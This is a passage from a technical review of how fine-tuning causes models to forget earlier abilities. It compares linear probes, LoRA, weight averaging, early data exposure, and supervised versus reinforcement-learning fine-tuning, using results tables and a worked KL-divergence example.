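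In Xia's experiments on EuroSAT, an equal average raised retained CIFAR-100 accuracy from 43.9% to 90.8%, and accuracy on the satellite images was 94.5%. The next table compares this with the other methods.

| Method | EuroSAT accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 85.1 | 100 |
| Training the last block only | 88.6 | 97.1 |
| Equal average of weights | 94.5 | 90.8 |
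| LoRA | 95.2 | 86.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 97.2 | 41.2 |

No method is best in both columns, which supports the view that adaptation requires some loss of generality. Full fine-tuning makes about two fifths fewer errors than LoRA on EuroSAT, so someone who needs only a satellite classifier may reasonably choose full fine-tuning.

But the loss of generality depends on how the model is fine-tuned. On SVHN, a probe on the original features reaches only 65%, so a good classifier has to change the features a lot. With LDIFS, CLIP reached 97.0% there and lost only 0.3 points on other datasets, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 97.3% and lost 11.1. Learning the task therefore didn't require most of the loss that ordinary fine-tuning caused, at least as measured by new probes. A user who wants to keep the original text-based head faces a harder trade-off, because the features must also stay aligned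 with that head.

### Exposure to later data during pre-training

A model's original developer can also make an ability more durable before anyone fine-tunes the model. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 135 million and 1 billion weights in three stages. They pre-trained each model on general web text, then trained it on a specialised subject, such as music, and finally fine-tuned it on something else, such as chemistry. In some runs, they mixed part of the specialised data into pre-training.

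The second stage continued until the models stopped improving on music. At that point, models with and without early exposure to the music data did about equally well. A difference appeared only after the chemistry stage, when the models that had seen more of the music data during pre-training predicted music text better.

Those models had also seen more music text in total. To remove this advantage, Feng and colleagues gave every model exactly one pass over the music data and varied how much of it came in pre-training rather than in the second stage. The more music data a model saw in pre-training, the worse it was at music after the second stage, but the better it was after the third.

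Feng and colleagues suggest that early exposure lets the model build specialised features that later training is less likely to disturb. Their evidence is the loss on held-out text, which also depends on how the final layers use the features, so probing the features at each of the three stages would be a more direct test. Early exposure also improved the trade-off between retaining performance on general web text and on the second-stage subject, but it isn't an option for someone who downloads a finished model.

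### Supervised and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

For language models, much of the recent debate is about where the training answers come from. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model to reproduce answers from people or from another model. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and makes the successful ones more likely.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested it on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the target task with little loss elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning caused considerably more forgetting. Removing the penalty that keeps a reinforcement-learning model close to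 its starting point made little difference in most cases, so the penalty was not the main reason for the lower forgetting.

The researchers attribute the difference to "on-policy" data, meaning answers that the model itself produces during training. Supervised training on correct answers from the original model still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. When the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training caused much less forgetting.

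Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, connect forgetting to how far the model's answers on the new task move from those of the original. They measure this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for new probabilities p and original probabilities q is

KL(p, q) = Σ p ln(p / q)

Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning mostly finds and rewards the first. A model that always gives the first answer has a divergence from the original of ln(1/0.30), or about 1.2. A model that learns from supervised examples to always give the second has a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. Both models are always right, but the second has moved much further from the original. The very small activation changes that Tsatsos saw after reinforcement learning fit this account, though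 they came from only a few models.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach dispute that the source of the answers is decisive. They repeated experiments from both sides of the comparison with different training settings. In one, they taught Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. Supervised training with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the setting that maximised the new-task score, but 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. The tool-use test has 97 examples, so the 1.03-point difference is about one question.

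They also retested the case where Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from supervised training, Llama-3.1-8B trained on general-knowledge questions. With new settings, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the target task with essentially no loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate in a similar comparison and found that the model learned too little, even with more passes through the data. Batch size may explain the disagreement, because smaller batches give the model more updates per pass, so it can still learn the task at a low learning rate.

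*Finetuning with Sampling* (late 2026) also narrows the gap, but by changing the supervised data instead of the training settings. It resamples existing answers to make them more like the model's own. On chemistry problems, this preserved earlier abilities better than a strong on-policy method. However, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning retained more of the earlier abilities at similar performance on the new task. One explanation it discusses is that successive tasks interfere with one another more under supervised training.

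On-policy training may still be easier to tune. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised training with self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answer and learns from a copy of itself that is given the correct one. Self-distillation retained earlier abilities over a wider range of settings. But choosing its settings only by performance on the new task could sharply reduce retention for a marginal gain. They recommend testing a small sample of earlier abilities while choosing the settings, with either method.
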